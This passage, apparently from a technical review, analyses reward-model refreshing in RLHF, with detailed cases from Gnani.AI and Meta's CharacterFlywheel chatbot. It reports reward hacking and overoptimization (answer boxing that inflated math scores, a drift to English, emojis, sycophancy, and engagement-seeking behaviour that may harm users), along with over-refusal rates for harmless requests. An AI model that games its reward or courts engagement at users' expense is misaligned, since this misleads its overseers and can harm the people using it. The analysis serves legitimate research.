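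In the first round, the team trained two versions from the same supervised model, using GRPO and rewards that programs or a fixed grader could assign. The version that Gnani.AI released was trained on math, structured data output, office tasks with tools, and multiple-choice questions. Its score on MATH, the set of competition problems that Ai2 also used, rose from 48.7 to 84.8. But it got worse at the Indian-language questions in XQuAD, a test where the model answers by copying a short span from a passage. Its F1 score on those questions, which measures word overlap with the correct span, fell from 36.5 to 17.2, while its score on the English questions rose from 67.2 to 78.9.

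The released version gave 91.7% of its answers to the Indian-language questions in English, up from 8.7%. No reward in its training explicitly targeted language, and an English answer could satisfy several of them. On prompts where the policy had tried both scripts, answers in Latin script earned 0.17 more reward on average, though they may also have differed in correctness or length.

The math gain was also less impressive than it looked, and it shows that even a reward from a checker can favor presentation. About 95% of the gain came from the model more often putting its final answer in a box, as the scoring program expected. Accuracy among boxed answers rose only from 91.1% to 92.6%. Some of the earlier unboxed answers may have been right, but the team did not regrade them.

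The other version also trained on instructions in Indian languages, with a reward of

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{lang}} - 0.3\,R_{\text{rep}}$$

The task term is the share of instructions followed, the language term is the share of answer words in the right script, and the last term penalizes repetition. This version reached an F1 score of 50.4 on the Indian-language questions. It scored about 13 points lower than the released version on a coding benchmark and 14 points lower on a broad test of knowledge. The two versions differed in prompts, rewards and training settings, so the study cannot show which changes helped or hurt.

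In the second round, the team replaced these rewards with a generative judge trained on 262,834 examples, 72% from its own Indian-language preference data and the rest from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3. The 26-billion-parameter judge did better on public tests of judging than a 235-billion-parameter reference judge, scoring 90.8 against 87.3 on one test. The team then froze the judge and trained the policy against it. In the third round, the team used no reward. It used distillation, training the model to match the next-token probabilities of the first-round version.

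The table follows the version with the language reward. The second and third rounds are measured after 20 training steps.

| Test | Round 1: checks | Round 2: frozen judge | Round 3: distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying an answer from a passage, Indian languages (F1) | 50.4 | 17.7 | 47.1 |
| Following instructions about a passage, Indian languages | 60.0 | 64.0 | Not scored |
| Following translated instructions, Indian languages | 63.3 | 59.1 | Not scored |
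| IFBench, instructions in English | 50.3 | 45.3 | Not scored |
| AIME 2025, competition math | 65.4 | 67.1 | Not scored |

Training against the judge improved some skills and nearly eliminated another. Raj and colleagues had attributed the first round's losses to rewards that did not cover the skill, but the judge reads the whole answer, so it could have penalized a bad one. They suspect, but have not tested, that helpfulness comparisons favor a full explanation over a few copied words. Answer lengths are consistent with this. Before this training, the median answer on the test was 18 characters. Models trained against the judge, starting from the released version, had medians of 83 to 210 characters, even though the team had added a bonus for the shortest good answer.

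Longer answers automatically lower F1. If the correct span is three words and the model gives it inside a 20-word sentence, F1 is only 0.26. But length can't be the whole explanation, because by the second round the team's exact-match test also gave credit when the correct span appeared word for word inside a longer answer, and only 1.9% of answers passed.

The third round recovered about 90% of the lost F1. The success was limited because the model learned to imitate an earlier version that still scores higher. The team tested the result only on this benchmark, so it is unknown whether the second round's gains survived. Meta had similarly used samples from earlier versions of Llama 2 to restore the model's lost ability to rhyme.

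The losses are large, but they come from one training run on one branch of one model, and the benchmark scores have no error bars. The study also can't show what effect an updated reward model would have had. New comparisons would have helped only if they included questions of this kind and the annotators preferred the short, exact answer.

An update at the end of the round would also have come too late for that policy. The score had collapsed after 20 steps, and the 40 steps of the first round took under six hours, so the damage may have been done within a day. Anthropic's policies restarted from the same initial model every week, so a skill lost in one round could come back in the next, whereas Gnani.AI continued from the damaged model and needed a separate round of training to repair it.

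## What happened when Meta refreshed the reward models of a deployed chatbot?

Meta kept retraining the reward models behind a chatbot in daily use and tested each new policy on the chatbot's users, whereas Gnani.AI froze its judge and measured the damage on benchmarks. Meta's March 2026 report on the process, which it called CharacterFlywheel, covers fifteen versions of a chatbot that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Engagement rose with most versions. The twelfth overfitted its reward model, although Meta had probably retrained it shortly before. Meta also published the accuracy of four successive reward models on four successive batches of comparisons, which neither Anthropic nor the Llama 2 team had done.

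### Fifteen versions and the cycle behind them

The chatbot is part of AI Studio, which Meta (2024) launched in the United States on 29 July 2024 to let people create and share AI characters. Since 10 August 2026, Meta has not let people create or edit characters, though existing ones remain active.

Meta built seven versions (V1 to V7) before the launch and eight (V8 to V15) after it. Meta writes that the work ended in April 2025, but its table of release dates puts V15 on 25 March. It also says it started from Llama 3.1, but V1 to V7 are all dated before that model's public release on 23 July 2024, so the early versions may have used older or unfinished checkpoints. Between V2 and V3, the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 26.5% to 41.3%, which chat data alone would hardly explain.

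Work on a version started with new conversations, some from user traffic and some from chats internal users and domain experts had with the models. Annotators compared answers to existing conversations (static chats). They also talked to the models themselves and chose between two answers at every turn (interactive chats). They flagged answers that broke a character's instructions and edited them where necessary.

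Meta trained two kinds of reward model on these comparisons. The pointwise model scores one answer at a time, as Anthropic's did, while the pairwise model predicts which of two answers people prefer. Meta added each new batch of comparisons to the old ones before retraining. This counts as a full refresh because the conversations came from recent versions of the product.

For rejection sampling, Meta picked the most suitable model for each prompt from a pool that included 405-billion-parameter versions. If even the best answer scored below a threshold, Meta dropped the prompt. It then fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the selected answers, along with safety data, tool-use data and Llama 3.1's own training examples. Finally, Meta ran a short DPO stage as a patch for urgent safety and style problems.

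Reinforcement learning against the reward model came last. Meta first used online DPO and later GRPO, which raised one of its engagement measures by 1.52% more than online DPO in a test that started both from the same checkpoint. The KL penalty in this stage is weaker than it looks, because Meta measured the distance from a running average of the starting policy and later checkpoints, not from a fixed model. This average follows the policy, so slow drift reduces the reward less.

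### Did the small wins before launch add up?

Before launch, Meta had little user traffic to test on, so it relied mostly on annotators, who chatted with two models at once. At each turn, one of the two answers was chosen at random to continue the conversation, so that neither model could gain an advantage by steering the chat. Meta compared each version with GPT-4o and with the previous version, and also used its reward model to judge which of two successive versions was better.

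| Version | Win rate against GPT-4o, people (%) | Win rate against previous version, people (%) | Win rate against previous version, reward model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2 | 38.5 | 51.3 | 53.6 |
| V3 | 37.4 | 50.4 | 56.5 |
| V4 | 39.6 | 50.2 | 57.4 |
| V5 | 44.1 | 52.0 | 57.6 |
| V6 | 44.5 | 51.3 | 56.2 |
| V7 | 46.2 | 52.5 | 56.5 |

Taken together, the small wins of each version over the previous one, such as 50.4% or 51.3%, do seem to reflect real progress. Converting win rates to Elo points gives differences that can be added. V3 to V7 beat their predecessors by 3, 1, 14, 9 and 17 points, or about 44 in total. This agrees fairly well with the comparison against GPT-4o, where V2 was 81 points behind and V7 was 26 behind, a gain of 55.

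The two comparisons agree less well on single steps. V5 improved by 32 points against GPT-4o but beat V4 by only 14, and V3 did worse than V2 against GPT-4o but narrowly beat V2 head to head. Noise could account for this. If Meta had collected 1,000 comparisons for each figure, the standard error would be about 1.6 percentage points, or 11 Elo points, which is larger than three of the five steps. The overall trend is therefore more reliable than the result for any one version.

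The reward model's win rates for V3 to V7 add up to about 240 Elo points, more than five times the gain measured in human comparisons. Anthropic had seen the same kind of mismatch between predicted and measured gains. Careless annotators could explain some of it, because random choices pull a human win rate toward 50%, but they would have had to choose at random about four times in five to produce a gap this wide. Different prompts in the two tests may explain some of the rest. Whatever the cause, people would barely notice an update with a reward model win rate of 57% during this period.

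Meta also ran small tests of V2, V3 and V4 on live users. Engagement depth, a measure of how much people chat, rose by 3.2%, 2.6% and 2.1%, though the interval for V4 includes zero.

Meta's chatbot improved its score on IFEval, a benchmark of precise instructions, from 59.2% for V2 to 84.8% for V7. The Llama 70B model that Meta lists as the baseline scores 87.5%, so the early versions were far worse at following instructions than a general-purpose model, and later ones nearly caught up. The drop in answers that broke character instructions, from 26.6% for V2 to 5.8% for V8, is more relevant to the product. A language model graded that test, and on a broader set of prompts the rate fell only from about 27% to 16% by V15.

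### Reward models that aged within weeks

Meta trained four pointwise reward models, each on all the comparisons up to a given date in late 2024, and tested each model on the batch from every date. The table gives the percentage of annotators' choices that each model predicted correctly, first for static chats and then for interactive ones. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model trained on data up to | 23 September batch | 18 October batch | 18 November batch | 29 December batch |
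|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5 / 60.8 | 57.2 / 50.3 | 55.8 / 50.0 | 57.5 / 51.3 |
| 18 October | 71.5 / 63.4 | 72.1 / 64.4 | 55.7 / 51.0 | 55.5 / 52.1 |
| 18 November | 73.2 / 64.5 | 74.3 / 62.4 | 72.5 / 62.8 | 61.9 / 54.6 |
| 29 December | 74.2 / 64.4 | 73.5 / 63.1 | 75.4 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 66.9 |

The September model predicted 72.5% of the choices in its own static batch and 57.2% of those made less than four weeks later. On interactive chats, its accuracy fell to chance. The November model held up slightly better, but its accuracy still dropped by more than ten points on the December static batch, where the December model reached 74.2%. On interactive chats, the November model scored 54.6% and the December model 66.9%. Testing the November model only on November's comparisons would not have revealed this decline.

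Retraining barely reduced performance on older data. The October model scored 64.4% on its own interactive batch and the next model scored 62.4% on it, the largest drop in the table. So adding new batches to old ones works, at least in the sense that the reward model can learn the latest preferences without losing the earlier ones.

The new data only slightly improved accuracy on older batches, however. After three updates, accuracy on the September batch had risen from 72.5% to 74.2% for static chats and from 60.8% to 64.4% for interactive ones. Meta does not consider these gains significant and suggests that each batch has its own preference patterns. It also cites overall accuracy on all four static batches, which rose from 65.2% to 74.6%, as a sign that quality accumulates. Most of that rise comes from adding the batches to the training data, since the September model had trained on only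 one of the four and each update added another.

Fresh comparisons mostly don't help a reward model on older batches or on the batch after next, which suggests that they teach it little about good conversation in general. On the November static batch, the model refreshed in October scored 55.7% and the September model 55.8%, so the October update gave no improvement on the following month's comparisons. The November update did better, scoring 61.9% in December against 55.5% for the October model.

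The September model's accuracy fell at once and then stayed level, at 57.2%, 55.8% and 57.5%. Reward models are usually thought to age because the policy changes and they must score answers unlike those they trained on. If that were the cause, accuracy should keep falling as the policy moves farther away. The drop and plateau look at least as much like the result of differences between batches, such as who annotated them, which prompts Meta sampled or which models supplied the answers. Meta says it kept evaluation conversations separate from training ones, so the high scores on each model's own batch don't come simply from memorization, but a model could still learn the habits of one month's annotators.

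A change in annotation guidelines may also have affected the December figures. Meta credits the compatibility of its batches to consistent guidelines, but it also says it adjusted them for V13 to V15, after V12 failed at the end of November. If the December annotators were following new advice about emojis, the November model would have mispredicted their choices for a reason unrelated to how far the policy had moved.

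Annotator disagreement also makes these percentages harder to interpret. In a separate experiment, Meta had three people judge each pair of answers and trained reward models on their choices. Training barely improved the pointwise model's accuracy at predicting one randomly picked person's choice, which went from 59.0% to between 58.9% and 60.2%. On the pairs where all three people agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to about 71%. A reward model can therefore have learned something about people's preferences even if its accuracy on single choices is low. But this noise should affect a model's own batch as much as the next one, so it can't explain the drop in accuracy between them.

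### Engagement after the launch

After launch, Meta judged each version by A/B tests that randomly assigned users to the new model or the current one. Each group typically received 10% of the traffic, and the results covered seven days.

Engagement breadth is the average share of days on which a user took part:

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar{Y}_i$$

where n is the number of users in the group and $\bar{Y}_i$ is the share of days on which user i was active. Engagement depth is the total activity, such as messages sent, divided by the number of users with any activity at all:

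$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i A_i}$$

where $S_i$ is the user's activity and $A_i$ is 1 if that activity is above zero. The reported lift is the percentage by which the new model's group exceeds the other.

Depth leaves out people who never chat, so it can rise when light users leave. Suppose 50 people send 1,000 messages, a depth of 20. If a new model drives away ten people who would have sent two messages each, the other 40 send 980, and depth rises to 24.5 although nobody has written more. Breadth would fall in that case, so the two have to be read together.

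| Version | Release date | Breadth lift (%) | Depth lift (%) | Reward model win rate, internal traffic (%) | Reward model win rate, user traffic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | 19 August 2024 | −0.38 | +3.5 | 49.7 | 52.2 |
| V9 | 11 September 2024 | +1.73 | +1.4 | 59.4 | 53.6 |
| V10 | 30 September 2024 | +2.09 | +3.8 | 65.8 | 63.7 |
| V11 | 25 October 2024 | +4.47 | +18.2 | 63.7 | 66.5 |
| V12 | 25 November 2024 | +0.05 | −2.9 | 43.7 | 70.7 |
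| V13 | 5 January 2025 | +2.12 | +19.4 | 57.3 | 58.8 |
| V14 | 14 February 2025 | +8.8 | +11.2 | 57.3 | 68.1 |
| V15 | 25 March 2025 | +0.41 | +5.0 | 50.3 | 55.7 |

Meta's summary says that seven of eight versions improved engagement, which is true of the point estimates for breadth and depth separately. Judged by 95% confidence intervals, five versions clearly raised breadth, five clearly raised depth, and four (V10, V11, V13 and V14) did both.

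If every lift had lasted, the eight versions would together have raised breadth by about 21% and depth by about 74%. A seven-day test can't establish that the lifts lasted, since people may chat more with a new model just because it is new. Total engagement rose over the period in Meta's plot, but Meta cautions that model updates are not the only cause.

Two of the successful versions, V9 and V10, owe much of their gain to image generation rather than chat quality. V9 introduced image generation on request, and Meta measured a 1.7% breadth lift over a text-only version, which is V9's entire gain. In V10, the model began adding images unprompted where they might enrich the conversation. Meta calls this the main driver of engagement in V10 and puts the gain at 2.1%, again equal to the full breadth lift, though it also mentions other improvements. These figures make it hard to tell what the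 refreshed reward models contributed to either version.

### The failure of V12

V12 looked like the best version so far on the reward model for user traffic, which scored its answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time. The reward model for internal traffic did so only 43.7% of the time. User behavior agreed with the internal-traffic model, as breadth did not change and depth fell by 2.9% (interval about −5.6% to −0.2%). The loss was small and barely distinguishable from zero, but V11 had just gained 18%.

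Meta calls this overfitting to the user traffic on which it had trained the reward model, which is another name for overoptimization.

The paper's account of the failure does not name the reward model that V12 trained against, but the dates suggest it was the November one. The four reward models in the accuracy table are dated 23 September, 18 October, 18 November and 29 December. V10, V11, V12 and V13 each came out exactly seven days later, on 30 September, 25 October, 25 November and 5 January. The November reward model had just been trained on the newest comparisons available.

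If so, a fresh reward model did not prevent overoptimization. Meta also could not have foreseen the failure from the accuracy table. The November model predicted the following month's choices better than either of its predecessors had, at 61.9% on static chats against 57.2% and 55.7%, yet it was apparently used to train the one version that failed. MiniMax had run into the same problem with its own reward model.

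Meta also trained models to predict whether a user would continue the chat or give a thumbs-up, but concluded that these signals were unsuitable for direct optimization. Users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a useful clarifying question, and they tend to give one at the end of a chat, when flattery and pleasantries are common. A model trained on these signals therefore favors long answers and sycophancy. Meta cites "failure of the V12 experiment" among its reasons for using them only to rank answers in rejection sampling, which suggests that V12's reward included them. If so, the failure reflects flawed new signals as well as hard optimization against a refreshed reward model. V12 is also the first version for which Meta reports the win rate of a pairwise reward model, so the reward may have changed in more than one way.

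Meta also describes a sharp increase in emojis in V11 and V12, which it then corrected through new annotation guidelines and a different data mix. The appendix doesn't show this increase. The share of answers with an emoji was 20.2% for V10, 15.9% for V11 and 16.7% for V12, and it had been above 25% for V1 and V2. The two measurements may use different prompts. By Meta's account, V11 had the same emoji problem, yet it was one of Meta's greatest successes, so emojis alone are unlikely to explain V12's failure.

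Meta also tested where the emojis came from. It removed them from every answer before the reward model scored it, so adding them could not directly raise the reward. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Meta attributes this to language models imitating the style of earlier turns in the conversation, since the training prompts were full of emojis. The reward model may also have given higher scores to a gushing tone that tends to come with emojis, and this test would not rule that out. But if Meta is right, new comparisons would not have removed the habit, because it came from the prompts.

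### A speed limit for the reward

After V12, Meta made a rule limiting how much estimated improvement a developer should accept in one version. A new version's win rate according to the reward model should stay below 65%, ideally near 60%, and a wide gap between its internal and user-traffic win rates counts as a warning. By the usual formula, a 65% win rate corresponds to a lead of 0.62 reward points, and V12's 70.7% to a lead of 0.88.

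Meta writes that V13 to V15 kept to the rule and that their results support it. But V14 had a win rate of 68.1% on user traffic, and it produced the largest breadth lift of any version. Its pairwise win rate was 64.0%, which may be the figure Meta meant. V11 had reached 66.5% before the rule existed, and it raised depth by 18.2%. Elsewhere, Meta mentions a limit of 70%. One failure at 70.7% and successes at 66.5% and 68.1% are too few to locate the limit precisely.

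The gap between the two reward models separates V12 from the other versions better, at 27 points for V12 and no more than 11 for any other version. This resembles Anthropic's test, in which one reward model graded a policy trained against another, but Meta's two kinds of traffic came from different sources, so they are less likely to share mistakes. One failure is still weak evidence, and the gap would not reveal a quirk common to both kinds of traffic.

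V13 recovered with a depth lift of 19.4%, though some of that lift may only make up for V12's loss. If Meta tested V13 against V12, V13's gain over V11 is about 16%. V13 combined newer comparisons with a lower win rate target and revised annotation guidelines, so it's unclear whether the December refresh caused the recovery.

### Two successes of different kinds

V11 and V14 are Meta's most celebrated versions, and they succeeded in different ways. V11 mainly led people who were already chatting to send more messages, raising depth by 18.2% and breadth by 4.47%. V14 raised depth less (11.2%) but breadth almost twice as much (8.8%), so its users came back on more days.

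The appendix gives a likely reason for V14's breadth. The share of replies in the user's own language rose from 62.1% with V13 to 83.3% with V14 for Hindi, from 44.8% to 90.2% for Hindi written in Latin letters, and from 58.2% to 91.9% for Spanish. A chatbot that replies in English may be useless to a person in India who writes in Hindi. Gnani.AI's model had also switched to English when its rewards did not prevent it.

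Meta traced part of its language problem to the reward model, which favored English answers even when the prompt was in Hindi. It collected extra preference pairs to correct this, and also added examples of the failure to the fine-tuning and DPO data. On a hard test set, answers in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%. This targeted refresh resembles InternLM2's small patches. It is the clearest case in Meta's account of new comparisons correcting a known error in the reward model. Because Meta changed the fine-tuning data and the DPO pairs at the same time, it is unclear how much of the drop came from the corrected reward model. Meta also does not connect the language fix to V14's engagement.

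V14 also reduced refusals of harmless requests in user traffic from 19.3% to 14.9%, and its answers were about a fifth shorter than V11's. Any of these changes could lead people to return.

### Fresh prompts without fresh labels

Meta tested one part of the cycle, the use of newer prompts, in a controlled experiment. It ran reinforcement learning twice from the same checkpoint, once with prompts from the latest model's traffic and once with prompts from earlier versions' traffic. In an A/B test, the policy trained on the newer prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth.

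This depth gain is larger than five of the eight post-launch versions achieved in total, and it came from changing only the prompts. The change required no new annotator judgments, so it was not a refresh of the reward model.

Prompts from newer traffic help because each prompt is a conversation cut off partway, and the policy learns to write only the next answer. The earlier answers came from whichever model was live at the time. If that model was several versions old, the policy is trained to continue conversations in a style it no longer uses, which its own users will never see. Newer traffic also reflects current topics and popular characters, so the style of the earlier answers may not explain the whole gain.

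The emoji experiment suggests a drawback to using prompts from the latest traffic. These prompts also contain the latest model's bad habits, which the policy tends to copy and amplify. Meta found "OMG" in 4.14% of answers and "mind blown" in 3.2%, and wrote a filter that strips overused phrases from the prompts and the fine-tuning data. Repetitive phrases in live traffic fell by 60%.

Meta also stopped selecting the prompts in the traffic whose answers scored lowest, a common approach meant to find the hardest prompts. It found that its reward model gave longer conversations lower scores regardless of quality, so this approach selected four times too many role-play and romantic chats. Meta switched to prompts whose sampled answers varied most in score.

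### Engagement and benefit

These increases measure how often and how much people chat. Meta also tracked safety, refusals, tone and general benchmarks, and deployed only versions that passed automated checks and red-teaming. These measurements and checks do not establish whether the people who sent 18% more messages were better off for it.

Long conversations can have unhealthy causes. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the logs of chatbot users, many of them very heavy users, and reports that after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience also predicted longer conversations. These are correlations in an unusual group of people. But if such messages do lengthen chats, a policy rewarded for depth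 would be rewarded for producing them, and annotators or users who enjoy them would teach each refreshed reward model to score them highly.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) follows users over time and finds that more intensive use, more companionship and more self-disclosure were associated with continued use, which was in turn associated with lower well-being later. These indirect associations are small (standardized effects of −0.02 to −0.03), and early use had no direct link to later well-being. The study accounts for how people felt at the start but can't rule out other reasons why some of them both kept chatting and felt worse. This is weak evidence of harm, but it is a reason not to assume that higher engagement is a benefit. Seven-day tests like Meta's would be too short to detect an effect that builds over months of use.

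*Position* (2026) argues that a developer can make a model safe and well aligned by current standards while training it to hold people's attention in the short term. That describes the risk in Meta's set-up better than overoptimization does, because the policy could serve its users badly even if a refreshed reward model predicted engagement perfectly.

*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a dialogue system that also learns from user behavior, but its target is a composite of longer-term outcomes tied to welfare. The composite gives weight to signs of therapeutic progress so that the policy gets no reward for retention alone. The developers also screened for reward hacking before deployment and would have stopped their A/B test if distress or complaints had risen. They acknowledge that the same method could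 just as easily maximize engagement.

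## Can the reported gains be credited to the refresh?

A reported gain is evidence for refreshing the reward model only if errors in that model could not have produced the number and no other change could have produced the improvement. Meta's A/B tests measured each chatbot version by its users' behavior, without a reward model. Most other teams used measures more closely related to the reward they were optimizing, and every team changed several things in each round.

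### How independent are the measurements?

A measurement is independent of the reward if it doesn't share the reward model's mistakes. The reports use five kinds.

| Instrument | Who used it | Independence from the reward being optimized |
|---|---|---|
| The newest reward model | Anthropic, Touvron and colleagues, *CharacterFlywheel* | None, if the policy trained against the same model |
| People comparing answers | Anthropic (crowdworker Elo), Touvron and colleagues, *CharacterFlywheel* (before launch) | High for errors that only the reward model makes, low for tastes that the annotators passed on to it |
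| A language model as judge | Touvron and colleagues, InternLM2, Tülu 3, Kimi K2 | Moderate. The judge may share a preference for certain styles |
| Public benchmarks with checkable answers | InternLM2, Tülu 3, MiniMax-M1, *CharacterFlywheel* | High, unless the same kind of check is also the reward |
| Live A/B tests | *CharacterFlywheel* | High, unless the reward includes predictions of user behavior |

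Human comparisons are less independent when the same people also label the training data. Anthropic and Meta both used some annotation votes as training data and also to measure which version was better. Before its chatbot launched, Meta also used the same procedure for human evaluation as for interactive annotation. If annotators like a flaw, such as the broken web addresses that Anthropic's crowdworkers rewarded, it will raise both reward model scores and evaluation results. Evaluators who never label training data would at least not be judging a policy trained on their own votes.

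A similar overlap can affect language-model judges. GPT-4o rated the answers that Ai2 used to train Tülu 3 with DPO, and another GPT-4 model graded Tülu 3 on AlpacaEval 2. Touvron and colleagues had more reason to call GPT-4 "more neutral", because Meta's own annotators had supplied the comparisons for its reward models.

Public benchmarks avoid most of this overlap but often measure something the reward was never meant to improve. Meta's seventh chatbot version scored 50.5% on MATH and 66.6% on MBPP, a set of programming problems, compared with 68.0% and 86.0% for the Llama 70B model it started from. Over the same period, people preferred the chatbot's answers to GPT-4o's more and more often. The benchmarks are useful for spotting side effects, but they don't show whether Meta's reward models were getting better at judging conversation.

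Some reports instead measure the reward model's accuracy on human comparisons. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) concludes from repeated experiments that two reward model benchmarks, RewardBench and RMB, do not accurately predict how well a policy trained against the reward model will perform. It also reports that a different public reward model did best on each benchmark. An accuracy gain like the 22.7 points that NVIDIA measured between its two HelpSteer datasets could therefore lead to a much better policy or to one that is hardly better.

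Even live tests can overlap with the reward. Meta's composite reward included models that predict user behavior, one of which predicted whether a user would reply within ten minutes. That is close to engagement depth, which the A/B tests measured. The overlap matters mainly if engagement is a proxy for whether people are better off, rather than the goal itself.

### Why the newest reward model can't rank the versions

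Developers often use the latest reward model to compare model versions because it is fast and nearly free. Suppose its score is r = q + e, where q is the score that people's preferences would justify and e is the reward model's error. Picking the version with the highest r favors a high e as much as a high q. If q and e are unrelated and vary equally across versions, then on average half of the winner's lead over the other versions is error.

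Training makes the problem worse because the errors are no longer random. Every candidate has been trained to raise r, and raising e is often the easier way to do it.

A refresh also biases the comparison toward the newest policy. Suppose two successive policies are equally good, and each has one bad habit that its own reward model overrates by 0.3 points. Annotators have already seen the older policy's habit, so the refreshed reward model no longer overrates it, but they haven't yet seen the newer policy's. The refreshed model therefore scores the newer policy 0.3 points higher, which is a win rate of 57%. The same thing happens after the next refresh, so the win rates look like steady progress while quality stays the same.

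The 0.3 is made up, but an error of that size would be enough to explain a gap in Meta's results. Its reward models gave V2 to V7 of the chatbot win rates of 54% to 58% over their predecessors, while people gave them 50% to 53%.

The following round's reward model would give a fairer comparison, since its training data would include annotators' comparisons of answers from both policies. A company that refreshes regularly has such a model within weeks, and rescoring old answers takes very little compute. Meta's win rates are also hard to compare because the company periodically updated the prompts behind them, so a 57% win rate for one version and the same rate for the next may come from different prompts.

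Testing on new prompts doesn't solve the problem if the same reward model scores the answers. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes an open recipe that trains a policy against an existing public reward model and collects no new labels. Every five steps, the developers checked the policy on held-out prompts, using that reward model to score the answers. This would catch a policy that had only learned to answer the training prompts, but it would miss a flaw that the reward model rewards on every prompt.

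A final human evaluation solves only part of the problem. Llama 2 first used the latest reward models to select among candidate models, so the one people would have liked best could have been dropped before the human evaluation.

### What else changes in a round

The reward model is only one of many things that change between versions:

- **Data volume:** Llama 2's weekly batches grew from about 5,600 comparisons to 249,000.
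- **Prompts:** Meta gave its annotators more complex prompts as Llama 3 improved.
- **Supervised data:** Meta rebuilt its chatbot's rejection-sampling data from recent traffic for each version.
- **Algorithm:** Meta added PPO to Llama 2's training after the fourth version.
- **Annotators:** Anthropic's pool of crowdworkers changed during the project.
- **Product features:** Meta's chatbot began generating images in V9.

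Some of these changes are part of refreshing, because collecting new comparisons adds to the total and the conversations they come from supply new prompts. A company therefore has to decide what it wants to credit. Retraining on 20,000 new labels may help because there are more labels, because they are recent, or because they cover the newest policy's answers, and only the last reason is specific to the refresh.

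Meta ran separate A/B tests of newer prompts, of image generation, and of GRPO against online DPO, so it could test one change at a time, but *CharacterFlywheel* reports no such test of a reward model update. Meta could have trained two policies from the same checkpoint on the same prompts, one with October's reward model and one with November's, and tested each on 10% of users. That test would have been especially informative because V12 failed soon after the November update.

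### The missing experiment

A direct test needs two arms that start from the same policy and use the same computing power, prompts, supervised data and number of human comparisons. In the refreshed arm, annotators compare answers from the newest policy in every round, and the team retrains the reward model on all the comparisons so far. In the frozen arm, the team collects all its comparisons at the start, on answers from the starting policy, and trains the reward model only once. After each round, people who did none of the labeling compare the two arms' answers without knowing which is which.

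Anthropic restarted its policy from the same model every week, so a comparison arm with a frozen reward model could take little extra compute. If the prompts were also fixed, each restart would produce the same policy apart from random variation, and a single training run could serve as the comparison for every round. But each Llama 2 version learned from answers written by the one before, so a frozen arm there would have to go through every round.

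A change in the annotators could still look like a benefit of refreshing, because all the frozen arm's labels date from the start. Anthropic's equal-sized run had the same problem. A third arm would deal with this. Annotators would keep comparing the starting policy's answers at the same pace as in the refreshed arm, and the team would retrain the reward model on those labels. The third arm and the refreshed arm would then differ only in which policy wrote the answers.

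The number of judgments depends on the size of the effect. People preferred Meta's pre-launch versions to their predecessors between 50.2% and 52.5% of the time, and each of those gains came from the whole round. A win rate of 52% is therefore a fairly generous guess for the refresh alone. For a true win rate p, the required number of independent comparisons is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^2}{(p - 0.5)^2}$$

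The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With p = 0.52, the numerator is about 1.96 and the denominator is 0.0004, so n is about 4,900. Detecting a win rate of 55% would take about 780 comparisons, and detecting 51% would take about 19,600.

In practice the team would need more. In Llama 2's comparison with ChatGPT, 31.5% of the judgments were ties, and at that rate the team would need about 7,200 judgments to get 4,900 with a winner. Judgments from the same conversation also provide less information than judgments from separate conversations. With four per conversation and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the team would need 1.6 times as many judgments, or about 7,800 even without ties.

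These numbers are small compared with the training data. Llama 2's annotators made more than 1.4 million comparisons, and 4,900 is about a third of one percent of that.

Variation between training runs is more expensive to reduce. Suppose the same recipe, repeated with different random seeds, produces policies whose Elo scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 14 points, which is as large as the Elo gap implied by a 52% win rate. Collecting more judgments would not reduce this variation, because it comes from the policies themselves. Averaging five runs per arm would lower the standard deviation of the difference to about 6 points.

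### How close have researchers come?

None of the company reports includes this experiment. The closest published test appears to be a simulation at Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model in several ways, each with up to 200,000 preference labels. In the offline version, the starting policy wrote all the answers, and the team fitted the reward model once. In the periodic version, the newest policy wrote the answers, and the team retrained both the reward model and the policy from their starting points after every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels. The periodic version is close to Anthropic's weekly loop, and 200,000 labels allow nearly eight rounds.

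The team reports that the periodic version and the other alternatives did much better than the offline version, but it plots the periodic version's win rates without stating any in the text. The main result, matching offline training on 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000, comes from a more elaborate method. That method also updates the reward model after every batch and collects labels on the pairs it is least certain about, so the tenfold gain can't be credited to refreshing alone.

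The offline and periodic versions share their update rules and label budgets, which are the most important things to hold equal, but they don't use equal computing power. Because the periodic version retrains on all the data each time, eight full rounds would process about 4.5 times as much data as a single offline run. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback replaced people as both labeler and final judge. Its labels don't vary with fatigue or shifting standards, so the results show what refreshing does when the labels are consistent. The benefit could be smaller with real annotators.

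The simulator also helped the frozen arm, because the team used it to pick the checkpoint from each offline run with the best win rate on separate test prompts. Picking the best checkpoint avoids much of the damage that a frozen reward model can do. A company would need many human judgments to choose checkpoints this way, so the advantage of refreshing could be larger in practice than in this test.

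Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, compared keeping a reward model with replacing it midway through training. Starting from three checkpoints of a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, they continued training with either the original reward model or one of three stronger ones. Two other reward models provided the gold reward. All three replacements increased gold reward relative to the original, and their ranking was the same after 200 steps as after 30.

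That result supports updating the reward model, but not specifically refreshing it with comparisons of the current policy's answers, which the team did not collect. The original reward model had trained on 3,000 comparisons and the replacements on 20,000 or 80,000, so the extra data could account for the whole gain. The policies' answers also became longer and more heavily formatted with every replacement. The gold judges are reward models too, so some of the gain could come from the judges and the replacements both scoring that style highly.

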